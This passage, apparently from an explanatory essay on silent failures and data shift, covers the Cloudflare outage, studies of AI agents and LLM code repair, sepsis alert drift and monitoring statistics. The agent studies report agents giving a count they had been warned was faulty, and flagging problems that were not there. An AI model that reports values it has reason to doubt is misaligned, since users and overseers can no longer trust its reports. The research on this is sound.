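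The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name but didn't specify which database the table was in. This did no harm while only one database was visible to the query. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began to make visible a second database with the same columns, and the query started to return duplicates. These went into a file that normally listed about 60 features. The new file listed more than 200, the most that the software reading it had room for.

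Cloudflare writes that the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120, well below the limit. The list must have more than tripled to exceed the limit, and Cloudflare doesn't explain in its post-mortem where the other rows came from.

The fault was intermittent at first because the engineers were updating the database machines gradually, and the query returned duplicates only when it ran on an updated one. Each new file could be good or bad depending on which machine ran the query, so the network failed and recovered every few minutes. Once every machine had the update, every file was bad and the failure became constant. The early recoveries led the engineers to wrongly suspect an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, went down at the same time.

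An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors in Cloudflare's timeline (the post-mortem's introduction gives the start as 11:20). Engineers stopped the faulty files at 14:24 and had a good one in place by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan to prevent further outages, gives the length of the main disruption as about two hours and ten minutes, roughly an hour less than the company's timeline implies.

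### Error pages and zeros

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that handles each request, to a new one. The file exceeded the limit, and the new version stopped because it had no instructions for handling that error. Visitors got an error page, which the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes also recorded from outside Cloudflare.

The old version reported no errors but incorrectly gave all traffic a score of zero. Scores normally run from 1, almost certainly a bot, to 99, almost certainly a person. A zero means the model did not evaluate the request, and Cloudflare's *Bot scores* warns that it does not indicate a safe or human visitor. Customers set their own rules for acting on the score, and a rule that compares numbers treats zero as lower than 1.

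The effect of a zero therefore depends on how the customer wrote the rule. The table shows the effect under rules suggested in Cloudflare's 2026 guide *Challenge bad bots*.

| Customer's rule | Effect when every score is 0 |
|---|---|
| Block scores below 30, except known good bots | Blocks all human visitors |
| Block a score of 1 and test visitors who score 2 to 29 | Lets all bots through |
| No rule based on the score | None |

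Suppose a shop receives 800 requests from people and 200 from harmful bots in an hour. Blocking a person is a loss of 4, and admitting a bot is a loss of 1. When every score is zero, the first rule blocks all the requests, for a loss of 3,200, and the second admits them all, for a loss of 200. If the scores normally separate people from bots perfectly, both rules usually give the same decisions, so the owner would have had no reason to prefer the second.

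The post-mortem confirms that customers who blocked bots would have seen many false positives. It doesn't give the number of people blocked or the share of customers still on the old proxy.

### Why silent failures lead straight to actions

Unlike a loud failure, a silent failure produces no error message. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) counts a failure as silent only if the tool also has not disclosed the problem. By this definition, a search that returns half the records and labels them as half is not a silent failure.

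When a model returns an error, the system has no probability to compare with the decision threshold, so it has to do something else, such as stop or ask a person. If the model instead returns a wrong but valid probability, the system compares it with the threshold as usual and acts immediately.

Error pages kept visitors out of Cloudflare customers' sites just as bot blocks did, but Cloudflare could count the errors. A site owner on the old proxy would have seen a sudden rise in traffic blocked as bots, which is also what a real bot attack looks like.

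In 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished its repairs. If the software can't read a new file, it now keeps using the last good one, or lets the traffic through if there isn't one. Cloudflare also releases most new configuration files in stages, as it already did with new software, and an automatic system reverses a release if the company's measurements get worse.

These changes would probably have prevented the outage, but they also replace an obvious failure with one that is harder to notice. An old file gradually becomes less useful against new bots, and letting all traffic through admits them, so staff need an alert when the fallback is in use. A staged release catches a fault only if the fault changes something the company measures. If the company measured only error pages, it would miss a file that gave every visitor a score of zero.

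### How often agents notice a wrong value

An AI agent reads each result before acting, so it might be better protected than a fixed rule. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this with six models on 24 tasks in simulated services, such as a file system, a trading platform and a travel-booking site. Most of the 1,920 runs included one deliberate fault: the tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a field as if its name had changed, or returned a plausible wrong value. To create wrong values, the test software changed a number by 20–60%, removed an item from a list or replaced a field.

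A language model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judging model had no information about which runs contained faults.

| Result from the tool | Runs | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 936 | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Normal result, no fault | 306 | 26.8% |

The last row matters because agents sometimes report problems that don't exist. If they do so equally often when the value is wrong, they recognised only about 44% of the wrong values, since (0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) = 0.44. The same calculation gives 88% for error messages.

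Agents noticed 91.2% of the renamed fields because the tool rejected the call, and the kind of error message made almost no difference. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the calendar accepted the outdated field, so the same kind of change caused a failure with no error message.

Kraishan also added an instruction to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. The two Claude models in this test detected 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it, so it had no clear effect. Models that reason at length before answering noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about as often.

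To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of the simulated services with that of a separate run without a fault. The final states matched in 60.4% of runs with a wrong value and 63.3% of runs without a fault, a difference that could be due to chance. But this measure leaves out what the agent tells the user. If the agent misreports an account balance, the account is unchanged, but the user may still make a bad decision.

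The detection rates are approximate. The judge agreed with a human coder in 86% of the 92 runs that both assessed. An agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counts as having missed it. The models were released in 2025 or earlier.

Newer models have the same weakness. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 167 online retail situations. Each model continued the same partly completed task after receiving a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit failure. Wrong values cut the success rate roughly in half and were consistently harder to handle than explicit failures. With a checking tool, agents noticed errors and fetched the data again more often, but the improvement in final success was limited.

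*RITE* leaves out values that used to be correct because the agent has no dated evidence that they are obsolete. Some silent errors cannot be detected from the available information. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that in fault tests generally, two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though later tool calls revealed the truth in only one of them.

### When a warning is not enough

An agent may use a suspicious result even after noticing it. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, first looked for silent failures in 15 public research databases and found at least one in 11. For example, a program that searches the NCBI biology databases for human samples with the filter "organism=human" gets the count for all species, because the site ignores the misnamed filter. Counts were up to 691 times too large.

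Such a count looks normal by itself, but further queries can show that it is wrong. Suppose a catalogue has 100 blue items, 30 of them large. The counts of large and non-large blue items should add up to 100. If the site ignores the size filter, both queries return 100, and the sum is 200.

Dip and colleagues ran this check on simulated services with seven open models and compared ways of using its result.

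| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers when the count was faulty |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" as an answer | 18.2% |
| Withhold the count from the agent | 1.7% |

Agents often mentioned the warning and lowered their stated confidence, but still gave the number. Withholding the count reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5% for three GPT-5.6 models, because the decision no longer depended on the agent.

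The guard's drawback is that the agent often gives no answer. When a quarter of the tasks had faults, the guarded agent answered 67% of all tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without the guard, about 24.6% of answers were wrong. If the unguarded agent answers every task, then for every 100 tasks the guard prevents about 22 wrong answers and leaves 33 tasks unanswered. The guard is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as no answer.

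### Testing a repaired program after an upgrade

Software upgrades can also change results without an error. Python 3.12's `sum()` function adds decimal numbers more accurately than it did in earlier versions. Summing a list of ten 0.1s used to give 0.9999999999999999 and now gives 1.0. A program that compares new totals with stored ones may then report a mismatch, even though nobody has changed the accounts.

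Companies increasingly ask language models to repair programs after an upgrade, and test each repair before using it. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often wrong repairs pass such tests. Its 73 tasks cover 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript) and the database program SQLite. Seven tasks are controls that the upgrade doesn't affect.

The test ran the repaired program on a few inputs and checked the output. The researchers then ran each program on hidden inputs to check whether it was correct. In the main part of the study, repairs came from a menu of documented code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair.

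They compared typical inputs with an added edge case, an unusual input chosen to trigger the change described in the release note. In the Python example, a typical input might be 1.50 and 2.25, which add up to 3.75 in both versions. Someone who had read the release note would know to try adding 0.1 ten times.

| Inputs used in the test | Wrong repairs released | Correct repairs blocked |
|---|---|---|
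| Typical only | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| Typical and one edge case from the release note | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Typical and up to three inputs written by GPT-5.6-luna | 7.0% | 1.0% |

In 18 of the 52 affected tasks used for this comparison, even the old, unrepaired program would have passed a check on typical inputs. Silent changes, which alter results without an error message, were the hardest to catch. Checks on typical inputs let through 57.1% of wrong repairs for silent changes, compared with 29.7% for changes that cause an error. Using the edge case reduced these rates to 8.0% and 5.3%.

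The 41.0% figure depends on which fragments were on the menu, so it doesn't predict how often a real repair will fail. On a larger menu, the edge case reduced the rate from 27.8% to 4.5%. When models chose the repairs from the original menu, the edge case reduced wrong releases in 456 attempts from 98 to 24 for Qwen3-8B and from 22 to 7 for GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model.

GPT-5.6-luna wrote its test inputs without seeing the program or the hidden inputs. The researchers took the expected outputs from the old program running on the old version, so they didn't have to rely on a model to predict the right answer. They also asked GPT-5.6-luna to mark inputs for which the old output no longer applied. Dropping those inputs raised the share of wrong repairs released from 7.0% to 15.7%, because the model had marked many of the inputs that revealed the change. Of two smaller models, one wrote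 inputs that caught too few wrong repairs, and the other wrote inputs that blocked too many correct ones.

### Programs written without a menu

Chen and colleagues then had three models write whole programs, with four attempts at each of the 52 tasks. The next table covers wrong programs that ran without an error on the typical input.

| Model | Wrong programs | Released on typical inputs | Released with the edge case |
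|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

The edge case helped much less with GPT-5.6-luna's programs. This may be because every model was given the release note, and the stronger model had already handled the obvious case. Its remaining mistakes may involve values that one extra input doesn't test. However, its 23 wrong programs involved only nine documented changes, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

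A company also needs to know how many of the programs it releases are wrong. The study's counts give these shares:

| Model | Released programs that were wrong, typical inputs | With the edge case |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21% | 6% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 30% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 9% | 6% |

With the edge case, the three models' released programs were about equally likely to be wrong. GPT-5.6-luna wrote more correct programs, 176 compared with 94 and 109, but the test missed more of its mistakes.

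Suppose a human review costs 1 and always finds any mistake, and releasing a wrong program costs 10. Review is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 10%. After a test on typical inputs, the company should review programs from the first two models but not those from GPT-5.6-luna. After a test that includes the edge case, it doesn't need to review programs from any of the three models.

A model's own tests are a poor substitute. Each model also supplied test inputs with expected outputs, but those outputs were often wrong, and the tests rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs, 49% of qwen3.6's and 13% of GPT-5.6-luna's.

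The researchers wrote the tasks, edge cases and hidden inputs themselves, which may have made the edge cases look more effective than they would be elsewhere. An AI audit objected to the correctness rules in 34 of the 73 tasks, most often because a rule seemed stricter than the task required. Three people, including the first author, reviewed objections of that kind in a sample of 40 tasks and upheld none of the 11 that the audit had raised. Other objections remain open, and the study didn't meet the standard for strong evidence that the researchers had set in advance. It also didn't cover web services or test OpenAI's more expensive GPT-5.6 models as repairers.

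The edge case may also help less with very recent changes. In six tasks on a SQLite version that came out in October 2026, probably after the models were trained, the edge case reduced the number of wrong programs released from five to four for gpt-oss-20b and from seven to four for qwen3.6.

One edge case tests only one of the inputs that a change affects. If a new version limits numbers to 4,300 digits, for example, a test with 5,000 digits won't catch a program that wrongly sets the limit at 4,400. Combining different inputs catches more errors. The researchers expanded the menu with wrong repairs that matched the old output on typical inputs. Of 297 such repairs, 31 passed the edge case and 24 passed GPT-5.6-luna's inputs, but only ten passed both.

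## Patient records: hospital risk alerts before and during COVID-19

Nobody could test a hospital's prediction model on COVID-19 patients before they arrived. In spring 2020, a widely used model that warns of sepsis began sending alerts at a rate that nurses at the University of Michigan found untenable, and the hospital switched the alerts off. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. Other hospital models have drifted slowly for years without such an obvious change.

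### From a patient's record to a nurse's response

Epic Systems supplies the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. The score is the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours, according to Karandeep Singh, who heads Michigan's clinical AI committee (Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). Michigan's system sent an alert when the score reached 6, and many other hospitals set the threshold at 5 or 6. A nurse or doctor then had to assess the patient and decide what to do.

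An alert threshold of 6% predicted risk is right under the threshold formula if missing a case does about 16 times as much harm as a needless alert. This assumes that the scores are calibrated and that a needless alert does the same harm however many others arrive that day.

The model was already weak before the pandemic. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in data from almost 40,000 Michigan hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019, and rarely found one that staff had not flagged, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. Later University of Michigan research found that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment (*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). Part of its apparent skill may therefore have come from signs that a doctor already suspected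 sepsis, such as an order for a blood test.

### Fewer patients, more alerts

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020. The hospitals belonged to four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. The researchers used an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned each hospital's data to the date of its first COVID-19 case.

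| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of the healthier patients. If that had been the only change, and none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, alerts would have stayed at 953 a day and the share of patients with an alert would have risen to about 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from additional patients with high scores.

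Those alerts may have been correct. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so a good model should have raised more alerts. Wong and colleagues did not check how many of the patients had sepsis, which they list as a limitation. The model's alerts depend only on what is in patients' records, so the higher count suggests input shift. If fever had also become a weaker sign of sepsis, which is concept drift, fewer of the alerts would have been correct, but their number would not have changed.

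The definition of a correct alert also matters. Hospitals had designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections, so an alert could correctly identify a dangerously ill COVID-19 patient and still prompt a nurse to start the wrong procedure.

### Michigan switches the alerts off

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses were the first to notice the problem. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the alerts were spurious and that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis.

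This explanation is plausible because COVID-19 causes fever without a bacterial infection. But the letter gives no count of false alerts, and the later study of 24 hospitals, which Singh also worked on, did not measure accuracy either. There is strong evidence that alerts increased, but the evidence that the extra alerts were wrong is mostly the judgement of the staff who received them.

The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals, but the change varied among smaller ones. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested different sepsis models on records from two German hospitals and found no surge during the pandemic. At one of them, a heart and diabetes centre, the model missed a smaller share of sepsis cases in that period.

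### How a false alert for one patient delays care for another

Singh told Piatek that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts. Once they reach that limit, a false alert for one patient can harm another whose score is accurate.

Suppose staff can promptly check 100 alerts a day. Before the input shift, they receive 95 a day, 14 of them for real cases of sepsis, and check them all. That is about six false alerts for each real one, the ratio that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports for a model tested on 31,951 hospitalisations. After the shift, they receive 136 alerts, 43% more, and all the extra ones are false. If staff check alerts in no particular order, they check 74% promptly, so about four of the 14 patients with sepsis have to wait, although the model gives them the same scores as before.

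The excess-loss formula leaves out this harm because it treats each case separately. When staff are busy, the loss from a needless alert, F, includes the care that other patients don't get, so the best alert threshold rises.

Repeated false alerts may also make staff slower to respond when they do have time. As background to a model they developed at Siemens, Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues (2024) write in *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* that false alarms lead to "alarm fatigue", which delays treatment. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, adds that even accurate models can fail if their alerts worsen this fatigue or reach the wrong person at the wrong time. Wong and colleagues did not measure fatigue, so nobody knows how many patients, if any, received late treatment in spring 2020 because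 of the extra alerts.

### Nine years of kidney-injury predictions

Gradual shift is easier to study in past records that span many years. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested each, unchanged, on admissions from the next nine years. The models predicted which patients would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, while in hospital.

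Discrimination, a model's ability to give higher scores to patients who go on to have the condition than to those who don't, stayed steady. It is usually measured by the AUROC, or c-statistic, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The kidney models' AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023).

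All seven models increasingly overestimated the risk, so their calibration worsened. The share of patients with kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, and Davis and colleagues found that this fall was strongly linked to the growing overestimates. If only the base rate had changed, a score of 10% would correspond to a true risk of about 8.1% under Elkan's correction. A hospital that acts at 10% would then act on patients with scores between 10% and about 12.3% even though their true risk was below 10%.

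The overestimates grew over time in the regression models, which combine the inputs by a fairly simple formula, but stayed small in the random forest (a large set of decision trees whose results are averaged) and the neural network. These differences appeared alongside changes in the relation between the inputs and kidney injury. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, concludes that regression models need checking and updating more often. However, for predicting death within 30 days, one kind of regression, with a penalty that keeps its coefficients small, drifted about as little as the random forest.

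### Why a steady AUROC can hide bad decisions

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, much as correlation did not reflect the scale of the errors in Google Flu Trends. Suppose three patients have scores of 4%, 8% and 16%, and better care has halved their true risks to 2%, 4% and 8%. The order is the same, so the AUROC is too. But with a threshold of 6%, the system still sends alerts for two patients, although only one now has a true risk above 6%.

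EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of it on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and the actual death rate was 4.1%. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. Patients had become older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised their scores, while surgery and aftercare had improved. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. A hospital that reserved extra care for patients with a predicted risk of at least 5% would have given it to many whose true risk was well below that.

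Cabanillas Silva and colleagues trained a sepsis model for one of the German hospitals on data up to 2017 and tested it on data from the next four years.

| Year | Patients with sepsis | Patients with an alert | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.67% | 11.86% | 0.963 |
| 2019 | 1.49% | 13.12% | 0.964 |
| 2020 | 1.24% | 14.65% | 0.955 |
| 2021 | 1.66% | 17.17% | 0.956 |

The share of patients with an alert rose by 45%, although sepsis was about as common at the end as at the start. Even if every patient with sepsis triggered an alert, at most 14% of alerts were correct at the start and less than 10% at the end. The researchers think alerts probably rose because patients' records contained more observations each year. The rise began before the pandemic, so a hospital that looked only for a COVID-19 effect could have misidentified the cause.

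Cabanillas Silva and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model remained as useful as before. They used a measure called net benefit, which for N patients is

net benefit = (true alerts / N) − (false alerts / N) × t / (1 − t)

where t is the decision threshold. The model's threshold was 2.67%, so a false alert counts only about 1/36 as much as a true one. The roughly 50 extra false alerts per 1,000 patients therefore reduce net benefit by only as much as 1.4 missed cases would. That is a small loss if staff have time to spare. However, the researchers had set the threshold to balance the rates of missed cases and false alarms, rather than from the costs of each, and the formula has no limit on how many alerts staff can answer. Several of the researchers also work for Dedalus, a healthcare software company.

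A gradual shift can increase both missed cases and false alarms. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and compared its performance in that period and in 2017–2019. For every 100 patients in the later period, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms. At the study's threshold of 10%, a missed case counts nine times as much as a false alarm, so the one extra missed case accounts for more than half of the added loss.

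### Detecting harmful shift in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful shifts without waiting for patient outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. To detect a shift, they ran earlier and recent patients' records through the model and tested whether the distribution of its outputs differed between the two groups. The recent records came from a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

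The detector found no shift over the pandemic period as a whole but found one in April 2020, during the first wave. It also found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for blood clots). After the change in BNP testing, the AUROC fell by 0.26 among patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.12 among those with respiratory disease.

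Some changes did no detectable harm. Two of the Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, in 2015, and the detector found no shift. Finlayson and colleagues list switching to such a test as a change that can disrupt a model.

Subasri and colleagues then simulated updating the model from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating it when the detector found a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. The best version used the previous 60 days of data, partly because outcomes take time to reach the records. Training for too long made the model lose older patterns.

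The reported gain during the pandemic is hard to take at face value. The updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than the unchanged model's. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or less, close to chance. Yet AUROCs in the same study were 0.75 to 0.87 for five groups of diagnoses in a test set that included the pandemic. The result is reasonable evidence that updating helped, but not of how much it helped. The researchers also chose the settings that worked best in the simulation, and no doctor or nurse acted on the predictions.

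A longer comparison suggests that most updates can be small. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises later work by Davis and colleagues on kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, a monitoring system retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, which corrected the scores without changing the rest of the model. The updated model was better calibrated than the original, which overestimated the risk.

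### Who monitors a model after installation

Finlayson and colleagues say doctors and nurses should report predictions that conflict with their own judgement. They say a governance committee should monitor accuracy and calibration, make reporting easy and tell staff what it did about their reports. Michigan already had such a committee, which may be why it could act within a month.

Outside the hospital, responsibility for monitoring depends on the country. European Union law makes the manufacturer of a medical device responsible for monitoring it after sale (*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European authorities both encourage monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance, and many health systems lack the staff and equipment to monitor routinely (*Strategies for Embedding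 Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*). Only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for monitoring after installation, according to an earlier study cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025).

In November 2026, the American Medical Association published a brief that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities for clinical AI (Vaidya, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, 2026). The same month, the nonprofit ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

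A check at installation can't replace this work. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a new sepsis model at several US health systems, using data from immediately after each system adopted it. The results give hospitals a realistic baseline but can't show whether performance will last. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, which follows surgical risk models from 2014 to 2023, describes maintaining one model for the whole patient population as current practice. A hospital that does this and monitors only average performance could miss losses confined to small groups of patients, like those in Toronto.

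### Switching off, moving the threshold or retraining

Switching a model off takes effect at once and needs no new data, but staff may then miss cases that the model would have caught. In 18 studies of emergency departments, sepsis alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death (*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*). If 14 of every 100 patients would die without alerts, that would mean about three fewer deaths per 100. Hospitals may have improved sepsis care in other ways when they introduced the alerts, which could explain some of the difference. The Michigan model also rarely found cases that staff had missed, so pausing it probably did far less harm.

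The number of alerts that tell staff something new therefore matters more than the number that are correct. Suppose staff already know about seven of the 14 real cases in the earlier example. Before the shift, seven of 95 alerts are useful, or 7.4%, which is above the 6% needed to justify them. After it, seven of 136 are useful, or 5.1%, so switching the alerts off is better even before counting the delays to other patients. If staff know about none of the 14 cases, 10% of alerts are still useful after the shift, and the hospital should keep them but reduce their number.

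Raising the threshold does that almost as quickly, as it did for the hypothetical grocery store in the Instacart example. If the hospital can check 100 alerts, it would raise the threshold until only the 100 highest scores triggered one. This works if the extra false alerts have low scores. If COVID-19 patients with fever have the highest scores instead, the new threshold keeps all 41 extra false alerts and removes 36 of the original alerts, including some for patients with sepsis. The hospital has to check at least a sample of alerts to know which is happening.

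Recalibration is the better repair when a model still ranks patients well by risk, as the kidney and heart-surgery models did. It makes the alert threshold match the intended level of risk again, and the alerts can stay on. Retraining is necessary when the ranking itself has gone wrong, but it takes the longest. Michigan acted after less than four weeks, too soon to have the 60 days of recent data that worked best in Toronto. During a sudden shift, patients also have to depend on the old model, or on none, until there are enough outcomes to retrain it.

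Both repairs can go wrong if the alerts have been working. Van Calster and colleagues point out that when a model leads staff to prevent harm, its predictions no longer match what happens. Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% risk, and treatment after the alert prevents half of the cases. The hospital records 15 cases, so the model seems to overestimate the risk twofold. If engineers halve the scores and the alert threshold is 20%, similar patients will later score 15%, get no alert, and face the full 30% risk.

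A 2026 review, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, recommends that hospitals decide in advance how they will respond to drift. For a sudden surge like Michigan's, a sensible plan would be to pause the alerts but keep calculating the scores without showing them to staff. Finlayson and colleagues recommend running models silently in this way when they are in a new setting. During a pause, the hospital could compare the scores with outcomes that the alerts had not influenced, and use that comparison to decide when to turn the alerts back on.

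## Monitoring: alarms on inputs compared with alarms on losses

The Toronto detector compared a model's outputs for earlier and recent patients, so it could raise an alarm before anyone knew which of the recent patients would die. Other monitors measure the loss from the model's errors, so they can't raise an alarm until the correct answers arrive. An alarm on inputs comes earlier, but many of the shifts that set it off do no harm and wouldn't set off an alarm on losses.

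### Two input alarms on small numbers

The earlier model errs on 5% of ordinary inputs and 30% of unusual ones, so its error rate rises from 7.5% to 17.5% when unusual inputs rise from 10% to 50% of the total. That share could either jump to 50% on day 1 or rise by 0.2 percentage points a day for 200 days.

The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of each kind of input in the reference window, r, with its current share, c, and adds up the results:

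PSI = Σ (c − r) × ln(c / r)

After the jump, unusual inputs contribute (0.5 − 0.1) × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.644 to the PSI and ordinary ones contribute (0.5 − 0.9) × ln(0.5 / 0.9) = 0.235, for a total of 0.879. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large shift, so the jump sets off an alarm on day 1. During the slow rise, the PSI reaches 0.1 on day 57 and 0.25 on day 96, when the error rate is already 12.3%. These figures assume a fixed reference window. If each week is compared with the previous one, the PSI stays at about 0.002 or less during the slow rise.

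The rule of thumb does not adjust for sample size. With ten equally common kinds of input and 100 inputs in each window, random variation alone gives an average PSI of nearly 0.2.

CUSUM, the running sum of deviations mentioned earlier, follows this rule:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − k)

Here x is today's share of unusual inputs and k is the normal share plus a small allowance. The alarm goes off when S reaches a limit h. Let k be 11% and h be 10 percentage points. During the slow rise, x first exceeds k on day 6, which adds 0.2 to S. The amount added grows by 0.2 each day, so S reaches 11 on day 15 and sets off the alarm when the error rate is only 8.25%. The jump adds 39 on day 1, which sets off the alarm immediately. Because S can't fall below zero, a long quiet period doesn't delay a later alarm. With 200 inputs a day, random variation alone would set off this alarm roughly once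 every one to two years.

Neither method measures harm. The PSI is also 0.879 if the share of unusual inputs falls from 50% to 10%, even though the error rate then drops from 17.5% to 7.5%. Both methods also miss pure concept drift, such as when people search for "mask" as often as before but want a different product.

### Detectable shifts that do no harm

Images are harder to compare than shares because each has hundreds or thousands of pixels. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of reducing each image to a few numbers and testing whether those numbers had the same distribution in old and new samples. The best method overall used the probabilities that the image classifier already produced. For each probability, they applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The table shows how often this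 method detected shifts they had created in handwritten digits and small photographs.

| New images | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In one experiment, the old photographs showed objects from angles of 0 to 175 degrees and the new ones showed the same objects from 180 to 355 degrees. The test detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. Testing also detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. Since larger samples reveal smaller differences, a system with millions of inputs a day will nearly always have some detectable shift.

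Rabanser and colleagues also suggested a way to check for harm that needs few labels. A second classifier learns to tell new images from old, and people label only the images that it most confidently identifies as new. If the original model does badly on those, the shift may be harmful. People had to label only 0.1% to 1% of the images. However, the most unusual images may also be the hardest, so the check could exaggerate the harm.

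The quantity a team tests also determines which shifts it can find. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. A chi-squared test on how often the model chose each option detected 95–99% of changes in how often each option was correct. Detectors based on the model's confidence or on numerical representations of the input missed them.

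### The same shift with a loss alarm

CUSUM can also track the daily error rate. Suppose labels arrive after ten days, and the allowance and limit are again one percentage point and ten. The last column of the table assumes that the model handles unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones, so the shift does no harm.

| Alarm | Jump | Slow rise | Harmless slow rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on inputs | day 1 | day 15 | day 15 |
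| CUSUM on errors | day 12 | day 50 | none |

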